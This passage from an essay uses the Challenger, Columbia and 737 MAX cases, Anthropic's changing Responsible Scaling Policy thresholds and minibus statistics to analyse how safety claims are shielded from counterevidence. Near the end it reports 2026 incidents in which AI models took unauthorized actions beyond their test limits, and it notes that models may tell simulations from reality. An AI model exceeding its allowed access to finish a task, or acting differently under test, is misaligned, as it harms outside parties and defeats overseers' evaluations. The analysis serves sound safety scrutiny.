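Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a similar weakness in safety cases for frontier AI, which often present a model as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at deployment. They write that aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. Their criticism is that the safety claim is poorly supported. If a developer uses "safe" to mean "we found no problems", the claim has also been redefined, and harm discovered later would not contradict it.

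### O-rings and turbine blades before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Gas had already eroded O-rings on several earlier flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), managers at NASA and at Morton-Thiokol, the company that made the booster motors, had come to see the problem as a tolerable violation of a design requirement.

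*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes how officials used the term "safety factor" to defend this view. On an earlier flight, 51-C, a ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep. Officials concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three.

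Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its normal load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The design has failed because the beam was not supposed to crack, just as the O-rings were not supposed to erode.

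The two meanings of "safety factor" correspond to different fractions:

engineer's safety factor = load that causes failure / load expected in use

officials' safety factor = erosion that causes failure / erosion already seen

The expected erosion was zero, so the engineer's definition cannot give a safety factor of three here. The officials replaced the expected load with damage that should not have happened. By their definition, any ring that erodes less than the failure depth has a safety factor above one, so only a ring that eroded to the point of failure could show that there was no margin.

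The officials' number did imply a prediction that erosion on the next flight would be less than three times as deep as before. They could have argued for that prediction if they had understood what caused the erosion. They had a mathematical model, but Feynman found that the data used to fit it lay as much as a factor of two above and below the curve. The strength of the gas stream was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes in the joint's putty. Gas could even get past a ring that had hardly eroded. Calling the number a safety factor made this uncertain forecast sound like a property of the design.

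Feynman found a plainer redefinition in the shuttle's liquid-fuel engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. Blades had cracked in a turbine that drives one of the fuel pumps. The original certification rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the certified time. NASA seems to have taken this rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which counted a cracked blade as a failure. The earliest observed cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made that the limit for the blades, although half that time would have followed the rule more closely. Later experiments produced cracks after 1,150 seconds.

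NASA defended this limit by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. Inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, which turned the cracks from a flight safety problem into a maintenance problem.

Feynman accepted that cracks in the shuttle engine's blades might grow slowly enough for a blade to survive a mission. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none had broken off. But he asked how anyone knew that cracks would always grow that slowly. The FAA was considering whether to give credit for the time between a crack and a fracture, but only where engineers had analysed it carefully using established models and the materials had been thoroughly tested. According to Feynman, the shuttle engine met none of these conditions. NASA had in effect replaced a claim that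 blades would not crack with a claim about how fast cracks grow, which needed its own evidence.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA later treated foam from the shuttle's external fuel tank as a maintenance problem too. The tank held very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and insulating foam kept ice from forming on it. Pieces often broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. On 16 January 2003, a large piece struck Columbia's wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the orbiter returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

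NASA's original requirements did not allow this. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the tank was to shed no debris from its critical zone, apart from material that normally wears away in the heat of ascent. The designers expected only tiny impacts, and they required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impact energies of only up to 0.006 foot-pounds. Debris on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, exceeded these limits so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

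NASA kept flying even though no mission ever met the debris requirements. The pieces of foam that came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter, were among the largest. The following table shows how NASA classified some of the main foam losses, including several from other parts of the tank.

| Launch and flight | What happened | How NASA classified it |
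|---|---|---|
| June 1983, STS-7 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of the bipod ramp came off | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the orbiter |
| January 1990, STS-32R | Foam loss extended into the ramp; inspectors found 111 hits on the orbiter's underside | In-Flight Anomaly, closed on the theory that trapped gas had pushed the foam off |
| June 1992, STS-50 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the ramp area; one tile gouge was the largest so far | "Accepted flight risk" in one office, "not considered a flight or safety issue" in another |
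| April 1993, STS-56 | Debris damaged a large area of tiles | "In family" |
| November 1997, STS-87 | Inspectors found 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch | "Out of family", later closed as an "accepted risk" |
| October 2002, STS-112 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp hit part of a booster | An "action" for the tank project, not an In-Flight Anomaly |

When NASA labelled an event an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific part of the organisation had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA had given this label to every earlier loss of ramp foam it knew about. After STS-112, its photo specialists recommended the same label again, but managers instead asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a correction. The report was due on 5 December, after the next scheduled launch, and was later postponed until after Columbia's last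 flight. The review before that flight did not discuss the STS-112 foam loss, because NASA's rules required discussion only of anomalies.

The written debris requirements never changed, but NASA's categories changed the consequences of violating them. An "in family" problem was one that NASA had previously experienced, analysed and understood, and managers could approve performance outside the limits as "in family" if it had happened before. The category worked much like the definitions by example on Popper's list, because each foam strike that managers approved became another example of normal foam loss.

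The category still excluded some damage. After STS-87, engineers compared the damage with the record of 71 similar flights and judged it "out of family". They then thinned and vented the foam over nine missions until managers considered the shedding "acceptable". But the board noted that this had only brought the shedding back to its previous level. Foam loss at that level still violated the original requirement.

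The other two labels contradicted each other. Calling foam an "accepted risk" meant admitting that it posed a threat, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that it did not. After STS-50, one office classified the event as an "accepted risk" and another classified it as "no safety-of-flight issue." The board concluded that managers had confused the two ideas.

Read strictly, NASA's own definitions did not allow either label for the foam loss. Both required the threat to be known and understood, but NASA could not explain why foam came off the left ramp and never the right one. An accepted risk also had to be unlikely to happen again. The board found that the left ramp had lost foam on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images to tell, or about one flight in ten. NASA had missed two of those seven losses until the board asked it to look again. People applied the labels more loosely than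 the definitions allowed, without changing the definitions themselves.

#### The review of 31 October 2002

At the review before the flight after STS-112, the tank project's manager presented a slide stating that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. This was a poor argument for flying, because NASA's earlier decisions about what to call foam loss had made it true. Another slide stated that foam had caused no "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights. In 1988, on STS-27R, debris had knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. The flight's commander later told the board that the heat might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be underneath. That debris probably came from the nose of a booster, not from the tank's foam, so the second slide was literally correct, but it left out the flight that should have worried the audience most.

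NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 per cent probability that foam would not come off the same place again. It based this figure on 61 flights, counting only those after the last known loss before STS-112, which left out three earlier losses. It also counted the right ramp, which had never lost foam. The board called the calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort", which comes close to accusing the office of intending to mislead. The shifting labels can be explained without such intent. The board thought that years of successful landings had conditioned managers to stop seeing foam as a danger, and that the International Space Station's construction schedule also influenced them.

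The people at the review eventually agreed to call foam an accepted risk. This label was more candid, but NASA did not change the tank or update its hazard report on foam. It had a procedure for redoing a hazard analysis after a design change, but not after an anomaly.

Engineers are entitled to relax a requirement that experience shows is too strict. A defender of NASA could say this is what happened, because debris had hit the orbiter on every flight and every orbiter had survived those hits. To relax the requirement properly, NASA would have had to state what size and speed of debris the orbiter could survive, test that statement, and ground the shuttle if larger pieces came off. The board found no thorough engineering analysis of this kind behind the assessments of foam.

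NASA could have built on a 1990 study in which Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that failed heat-shield tiles would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000. They attributed about 40 per cent of that risk to debris, and estimated that 85 per cent of the risk came from 15 per cent of the tile area. The numbers were uncertain and covered only tiles, but they were estimates of danger to the crew that later evidence could contradict. NASA praised the study, though the board thought the agency had never made full use of it.

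The board described the history of the foam with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. Calling this history an immunizing move is an interpretation, which draws on Popper to explain how the safety claim changed along with people's expectations. At first, a single large piece of foam contradicted the claim, but by October 2002 hardly anything short of serious damage to an orbiter would have done so.

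### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy lists capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as helping people build biological weapons. Under the early versions, a model that reached a threshold needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections against misuse and theft. The policy determines what the company has to argue, though it is not itself a safety case. If Anthropic redefines a threshold, it changes which test results count against the claim that a model needs no further protection.

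An early entry in Anthropic's public log of changes shows how to change a definition without hiding a failure. In October 2024 the company recorded that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended (Anthropic, 2026). It then clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months. The new rule is looser, but the log still lists the delay as a failure to meet the full letter of the policy.

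#### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The ASL-3 Security Standard required the company to show that it was highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal them. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. The new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

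Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines sophisticated insider risk by access, whereas "sophisticated" ordinarily means skilful. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. If such an employee copied the weights, even clumsily, the theft would not contradict the claim. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, so a reader who skips the footnote will think Anthropic is claiming more than it is.

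Anthropic made the change publicly, and the footnote states the new definition clearly. In the log, Anthropic calls it a minor revision and refers readers to the policy's changelog. In the policy, it promises to strengthen protection against insiders as it prepares for higher security levels. Critics can reasonably reply that employees with access to the weights are best placed to steal them. No known theft had contradicted the claim, so the change did not save it from a known counterexample. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard later that month, with the release of Claude Opus 4, so the claim used the narrower definition from the start.

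#### Automated AI research

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research when it was already finding the threshold hard to apply. In version 2.2, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case, an argument that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels. It had also promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

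On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

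The threshold in the later wording is much harder to meet. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, models reach it if they could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. A model that did all the work of junior researchers but could not replace senior ones would have reached AI R&D-4, but it would not reach the new threshold unless progress also accelerated.

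Anthropic's new policy replaces the duties attached to the old threshold with a weaker commitment. This commitment has a separate threshold, which covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model might reach this threshold before it could replace a junior researcher. The company will report on its models and expects to be able to make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage, but it gives no guarantee.

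Anthropic also had to define "dramatic acceleration". Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling research output does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.4, the company gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, making a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would compress two such years into one, making an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

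Anthropic announced this clarification and described it as a minor change that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. For anyone who had read the threshold as being about productivity, the clarification removed a class of potential falsifiers. It also made the claim more precise, since outsiders can calculate whether a reported gain is closer to 9 or to 81. They would still have difficulty checking the comparison, because nobody can directly observe part of the baseline, the rate that Anthropic would expect if AI had contributed little to the research.

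#### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic revised its higher weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". The wordings in versions 2.2 and 3.4 differ in several ways at once:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | New chemical and biological weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
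| Who uses the model | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Substantially improves the programme's ability to develop weapons | Replaces scarce expertise, so that the team does not need one of a few hundred leading specialists |

A model that greatly accelerated a state's existing weapons work without replacing a leading specialist would fall under the old wording but not the new one. But the new wording is more specific about the team, the harm and the missing expertise, so evaluators have a clearer idea of what to test. It also covers teams that may be weaker than a state programme. Each threshold therefore covers some cases that the other does not. A finding that a model falls below the new threshold should not reassure anyone who was worried about the cases that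 only the old one covered.

#### From safety levels to strong arguments

Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 2.2, the company still promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

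Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

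Critics can object that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, and that Anthropic has now withdrawn it in many such cases. This is a strong objection to the decision, but it does not show that Anthropic hid anything. The company publicly replaced its commitment with a weaker one, which is like openly raising the minibus limit from 1 to 2.

The move away from fixed safety levels is harder to judge. For each threshold, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have controlled the danger. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or protections developers will need. Established safety engineering somewhat supports this flexibility, since Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal to turn safety arguments for AI into rigid standards. The fixed levels were also less definite than they sound, because in version 2.2 Anthropic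 had not yet said what the ASL-4 protections for its higher weapons threshold would include.

But a claim that the company has a strong argument rules out very little until someone decides what would make an argument weak. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and says third parties would ideally decide. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is mandatory if the trust that helps oversee the company requests it, or if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

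The current policy includes safeguards against quiet redefinition. Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and log the differences. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds. For its separate list of safety goals, the company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. None of these rules requires the company to assess the same model under both the old and the new wording, and the log entries for the revised research and weapons thresholds do not include such a comparison. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model is below a threshold because of its capabilities or because the threshold moved.

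## Adding assumptions that absorb failures

An operator can also keep every definition unchanged and add a condition. Suppose each minibus carries an attendant who can take the controls when an alarm sounds. In six of the nine injury collisions, an alarm sounded and the attendant took more than two seconds to react. An engineer now adds "provided the attendant takes over within 2 seconds" to the safety claim of at most one injury collision per million kilometres.

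The six collisions stop counting against the claim because the attendants did not meet its new condition. Three collisions remain, which is the average for a fleet running exactly at the limit over 3 million kilometres. Such a fleet has a probability of about 0.58 of having three or more, so the record no longer looks bad. But the minibuses are as dangerous as before. Passengers cannot choose to ride only when the attendant will be quick, so all nine collisions still count in estimating their risk.

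A vaguer condition would protect the claim completely. Suppose the engineer writes "provided the attendant responds correctly" without defining a correct response. After any collision, a defender can argue that the attendant must have responded incorrectly, because a correct response would have prevented it. The claim stays true however many passengers are hurt, because the injury is the only evidence that the condition failed. This makes the condition an alibi clause, like the unmeasured needs that protect the law of demand.

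The two-second limit is much better because a clock can show whether the attendant was late without anyone looking at the damage. If the attendant was on time, the collision counts against the safety case. But this only works if the minibus records the times. Without those records, investigators may reason that a prompt attendant would have avoided the collision, so this one must have been slow, which turns the limit back into an alibi clause.

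### Testing the attendants

The operator can test this assumption before anyone is hurt. Suppose it sets off 200 alarms on ordinary trips without warning the attendants, and they take over within two seconds in 150 cases. The safety claim would not apply to a quarter of the alarms. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 19 and 31 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the kind of assumption. If "A technician serviced this minibus on 3 May" is false, the operator has a problem with one minibus. "Trained attendants take over within two seconds" is a general statement about how people behave, and the claim relies on it for every minibus in the fleet. If it is false, even the minibuses that have not yet had a collision are less safe than the operator thought.

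A general assumption can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing that it is false. Investigators may write six reports that each blame one slow attendant, and never conclude that attendants are often slow. Each report may be accurate, but the investigators are wrong to treat the six failures as unrelated lapses when together they are evidence against the assumption.

The operator can keep the condition and add a second claim, for example that attendants take over within two seconds in at least 99 per cent of alarms. Attendants who met that standard would be late about twice in 200 alarms, so 50 late responses are overwhelming evidence against it. The second claim makes the operator answerable for its attendants, whereas the first would hold even if they never took over in time. The operator could also redesign the minibus to brake by itself, which might make the condition unnecessary.

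### The assumed pilot in the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor had triggered software that Boeing had assessed as safe on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Boeing made this assumption years before the crashes, so it did not begin as a way of explaining them.

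The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

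#### What Boeing assumed

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) states that Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that the failure was unlikely and might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The two worse ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design requirements would be. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that Boeing did not consider the failure dangerous enough to need a second sensor.

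The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow memorised procedures. It made the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and the NTSB found them consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance.

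Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault with a standard procedure, and to deal with it within four seconds. FAA guidance assumed the same response time for a runaway stabilizer. The House committee reports that an international team of aviation authorities later looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none.

A four-second limit is specific enough to fail a test, so it was not an alibi clause. Boeing tested it, but its pilots faced an easier situation than airline pilots would.

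#### What Boeing tested

Boeing's engineers put pilots in a flight simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the force on the control column. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to MCAS regardless of what had triggered it.

But the cause affected the pilots' response. On the actual flights, the faulty sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft may stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator tests included neither the stick shaker nor the alerts. The pilots were in effect the backup for the sensor, and its failure made them less reliable in that role.

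Boeing also had a result that counted against the four-second assumption. In 2012 two of its pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator during a steadily tightening turn. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer then asked the test pilots whether the company should adopt the catastrophic rating, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise the fault quickly enough.

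According to the House committee, Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The documents gave four seconds as the typical reaction time and described the ten-second case as a separate scenario. Two pilots in one manoeuvre are too few to show how often pilots are slow, but when one of two professional test pilots misses a limit, engineers have good reason to test many more people before relying on that limit.

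In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also act at lower speeds. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment and kept the same rating. A few hours after approving the change, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA eventually agreed. Most MAX pilots therefore did not know that the system existed. Boeing argued that they did not need to know, because the procedure for a runaway stabilizer was the same whatever the cause. This argument is reasonable if pilots can recognise the fault from its effects alone, but the tests had not established that they could do so when a sensor was faulty.

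Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one. After the first crash, Indonesian investigators tested repeated activations in a simulator and found that the control column became too heavy to move after two that the pilot did not counter.

#### Three crews

Three crews are known to have faced the failure. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash. They countered MCAS several times before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He then turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

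On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully correct. The NTSB does not describe them using the cutout switches, so they apparently never did.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches soon after the second activation, and the flight data suggest that the pilots used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. The data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft dived.

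The NTSB concluded that the pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Boeing's reasoning can be reconstructed as the claim that an unintended MCAS activation is no worse than a major hazard, provided the pilots respond as assumed. None of the three flights contradicts this claim, because its condition was not met on any of them, so it could still be true after two crashes and 346 deaths. But passengers needed the aircraft to be safe with the pilots who would actually be flying it, and the crashes were strong evidence that it was not.

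#### After the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabilizer procedure in the flight manual. The expanded procedure described what pilots might notice if the sensor failed and instructed them to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. This was an improvement, because better-informed pilots are more likely to respond as assumed. Boeing was also working on new software, and the FAA had decided that the permanent remedy would be a design change, so neither meant to rely on the pilots indefinitely. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept flying with the original version of MCAS.

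Later that month, Boeing officials met representatives of the American Airlines pilots' union. Critics were saying that a single failure could bring the aircraft down. One official disagreed, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system" and that this had been the design criterion, "rightly or wrongly". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later defended the decision to keep the MAX flying in much the same way.

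This argument can also be used against the people who made it. If pilots are part of the system, then the system fails when they respond too slowly, just as it would if a pump were too slow. An engineer who lists a pump as a backup has to find out how often it fails, and the same should apply to a pilot. The officials treated the pilots as part of the system when they explained why the design was acceptable, so they could not blame the crash on the crew alone without now treating the pilots as separate from the system.

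The House committee also says that Bahrami and other FAA officials focused on blaming the Lion Air pilots at a briefing in February 2019 and described the crash as a "one-off". But the crash gave the FAA reason to doubt Boeing's general assumption about trained pilots, which applied to every MAX in service. "One-off" would have been a fair description if the cause had been peculiar to one crew.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But much of it is based on internal documents and recorded interviews, and the FAA's own calculations support the main criticism.

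#### The FAA's risk estimate

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged. They took the emergency directive into account and assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. They still projected more than 15 fatal crashes, about one every two years, and more than 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

The estimate gave a failure rate to an assumption that had served as a yes-or-no condition. This showed the FAA's staff that even a very good response rate would not make the design acceptable in the long run. The figure of 1 in 100 was also generous. Two crews had met the failure by then, and one of them had crashed. If 1 crew in 100 fails, the probability that at least one of two crews fails is about 0.02. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since people were looking at those two flights only because of the crash,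 and the directive was supposed to improve crews' responses. But nobody had tested whether it had raised the success rate to 99 in 100.

The FAA let the MAX continue flying and expected Boeing to have a remedy by July 2019. This was consistent with its estimate, because the fleet was still small and most of the predicted crashes lay decades ahead. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the predicted 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated roughly 115 aircraft-years. On these figures, the probability of a second crash in that period was about 1 per cent, or perhaps 2 per cent if the large fleet took many years to build up.

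The second crash came after little more than four months. The estimate was more likely too optimistic, though this could have been very bad luck. We cannot tell from the calculation which part was wrong, since the FAA may have underestimated how often the sensors fail, how often pilots fail, or both.

#### Assumptions about people that engineers can check

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers, who cannot avoid making assumptions about pilots, consider every alert that a failure can set off. It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume an appropriate response partly because they also had to show that their controls and warnings minimised crew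 errors.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international team that had looked into reaction times, went further. It recommended that designers remove or reduce hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots as the main protection, though it accepted that the existing standards had served aviation well for decades. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Both are design features, and correcting them makes the aircraft's safety depend less on how fast its pilots react.

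None of these investigations calls the assumption an immunizing move. The House committee comes closest when it writes that Boeing's engineers "assumed away the danger". Before the crashes, the assumption was an ordinary engineering premise that Boeing had tested poorly. It became an immunizing move when people used it to argue that the first crash did not show the aircraft was unsafe. Some of them may have sincerely believed that the pilots were to blame.

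### Misconfigured tests of AI models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and Meta attributed unauthorized actions by their AI models to misconfigured tests. Developers often test models in closed environments meant to keep them away from other people's computers. If someone misconfigures the environment, a model may be able to reach those computers.

As an explanation of access, this assumption is respectable and can be tested on its own. Engineers can check the settings and network records to find out whether the environment was open, without first looking at what the model did there. If it was closed, the explanation fails.

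A misconfiguration does not explain what the model did once it had access. The instructions may have wrongly described a real system as part of the exercise, in which case the same model might stay within its limits when its instructions are accurate. Alternatively, the model may exceed its limits whenever this helps it complete a task, and closed environments may have hidden the tendency. To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to examine the instructions and the record of the model's actions, as well as the network settings.

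A developer might combine the two issues by claiming that "our model does not interfere with outside systems, provided we configure its tests correctly". Neither company is known to have put it this way. In a properly closed environment the model cannot reach outside systems, so we learn almost nothing about the model from the claim. Any model would satisfy it, including one that would attack a stranger's computer at the first opportunity. A closed test environment also offers no protection in ordinary use, where people deliberately give models access to their files, email and the internet.

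To test conduct, evaluators must give a model the chance to exceed its limits. They can do this safely in a simulation with imitation outside systems, provided they state the limits clearly and deliberately make those systems reachable. An accidental opening then can't explain a violation. The July 2026 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, bear on the misconfiguration explanation to the extent that they met these conditions. Even then, a violation in a simulation would show that the model can exceed its limits without a configuration error, but not that it did so in the earlier incidents.

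Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, especially if the model could tell that the systems were imitations. And as with the minibuses, a clean record over a few runs would prove little.

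## Discounting adverse evidence

In four of the nine minibus collisions, the vehicle's log has gaps, so nobody can reconstruct how fast the minibus was moving or when it braked. An engineer proposes excluding these four from the count. This would shrink the set of accepted observations, O in the schema, but leave the safety claim's wording, definitions, conditions and limit unchanged.

Five collisions would remain. A fleet exactly at the limit of one collision per million kilometres has about a 0.18 probability of five or more in 3 million kilometres, so the record would no longer count against the claim.

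The proposal sounds careful, since engineers should not draw conclusions from bad data. But suppose only 10 per cent of all journeys have damaged logs. If the damage had nothing to do with collisions, about one of the nine collisions would fall among those journeys. The probabilities that none, one, two or three do so are 0.3874, 0.3874, 0.1722 and 0.0446, which leaves

1 − (0.3874 + 0.3874 + 0.1722 + 0.0446) ≈ 0.008

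for four or more. The operator has to explain this coincidence before using the exclusion. Perhaps the impact of a collision damages the logger, in which case the rule removes collisions because they are collisions. Or perhaps a power fault corrupts the log and also interferes with the brakes, in which case the rule removes the most dangerous journeys. The operator can investigate by checking whether the gaps begin at the moment of impact or some time before it.

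An operator who excludes journeys also has to exclude their distance. If journeys with damaged logs are of ordinary length, they cover 0.3 million kilometres. They include four collisions, or about 13 per million kilometres, compared with about 1.9 per million for the other journeys. The probability that a fleet at the limit would have four or more collisions in that distance is about 0.0003. Unless the collisions damaged the logs, the engineer is proposing to discard the strongest evidence in the record.

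Police reports also count as evidence of collisions under the minibus claim, so a damaged log is no reason to leave out a collision that the police recorded.

### Unreliable reports, faulty instruments and one-offs

People are often right to call a report unreliable. Two weeks after a minibus journey, a passenger might report neck pain from hard braking, though nobody else felt a jolt and a doctor finds an older injury. The older injury is a reason to doubt the report, and anyone can check for it without assuming that the minibus is safe. But an engineer who argues that the passenger must be mistaken because the minibus cannot brake that hard is using the safety claim to reject evidence against it.

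An engineer who suspects that a sensor exaggerates sudden braking can have it tested in a workshop. But a faulty sensor is probably also wrong when its readings are reassuring, so an engineer who distrusts the alarming readings should stop relying on the reassuring ones too.

An investigator can accept every report and still discount the evidence by treating each event as a one-off. One collision involved wet leaves, another a child's scooter and a third a badly parked van. No two accidents are alike in every detail, so an investigator can always find something unusual about the latest one. But the minibus claim already allows for unusual events by setting a limit above zero, so a collision still counts towards that limit after it has been explained.

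### Unequal standards of evidence

Suppose the operator counts an injury collision only if the log, a police report and a hospital record all confirm it, but counts a journey as safe if nobody complains. If only half of the real injury collisions pass this test, a fleet with a true rate of 2 per million kilometres will have a recorded rate of 1 on average, which is exactly the limit. The strict test would be fair if the makers had also used it to set the limit, but they based the limit on an unfiltered count.

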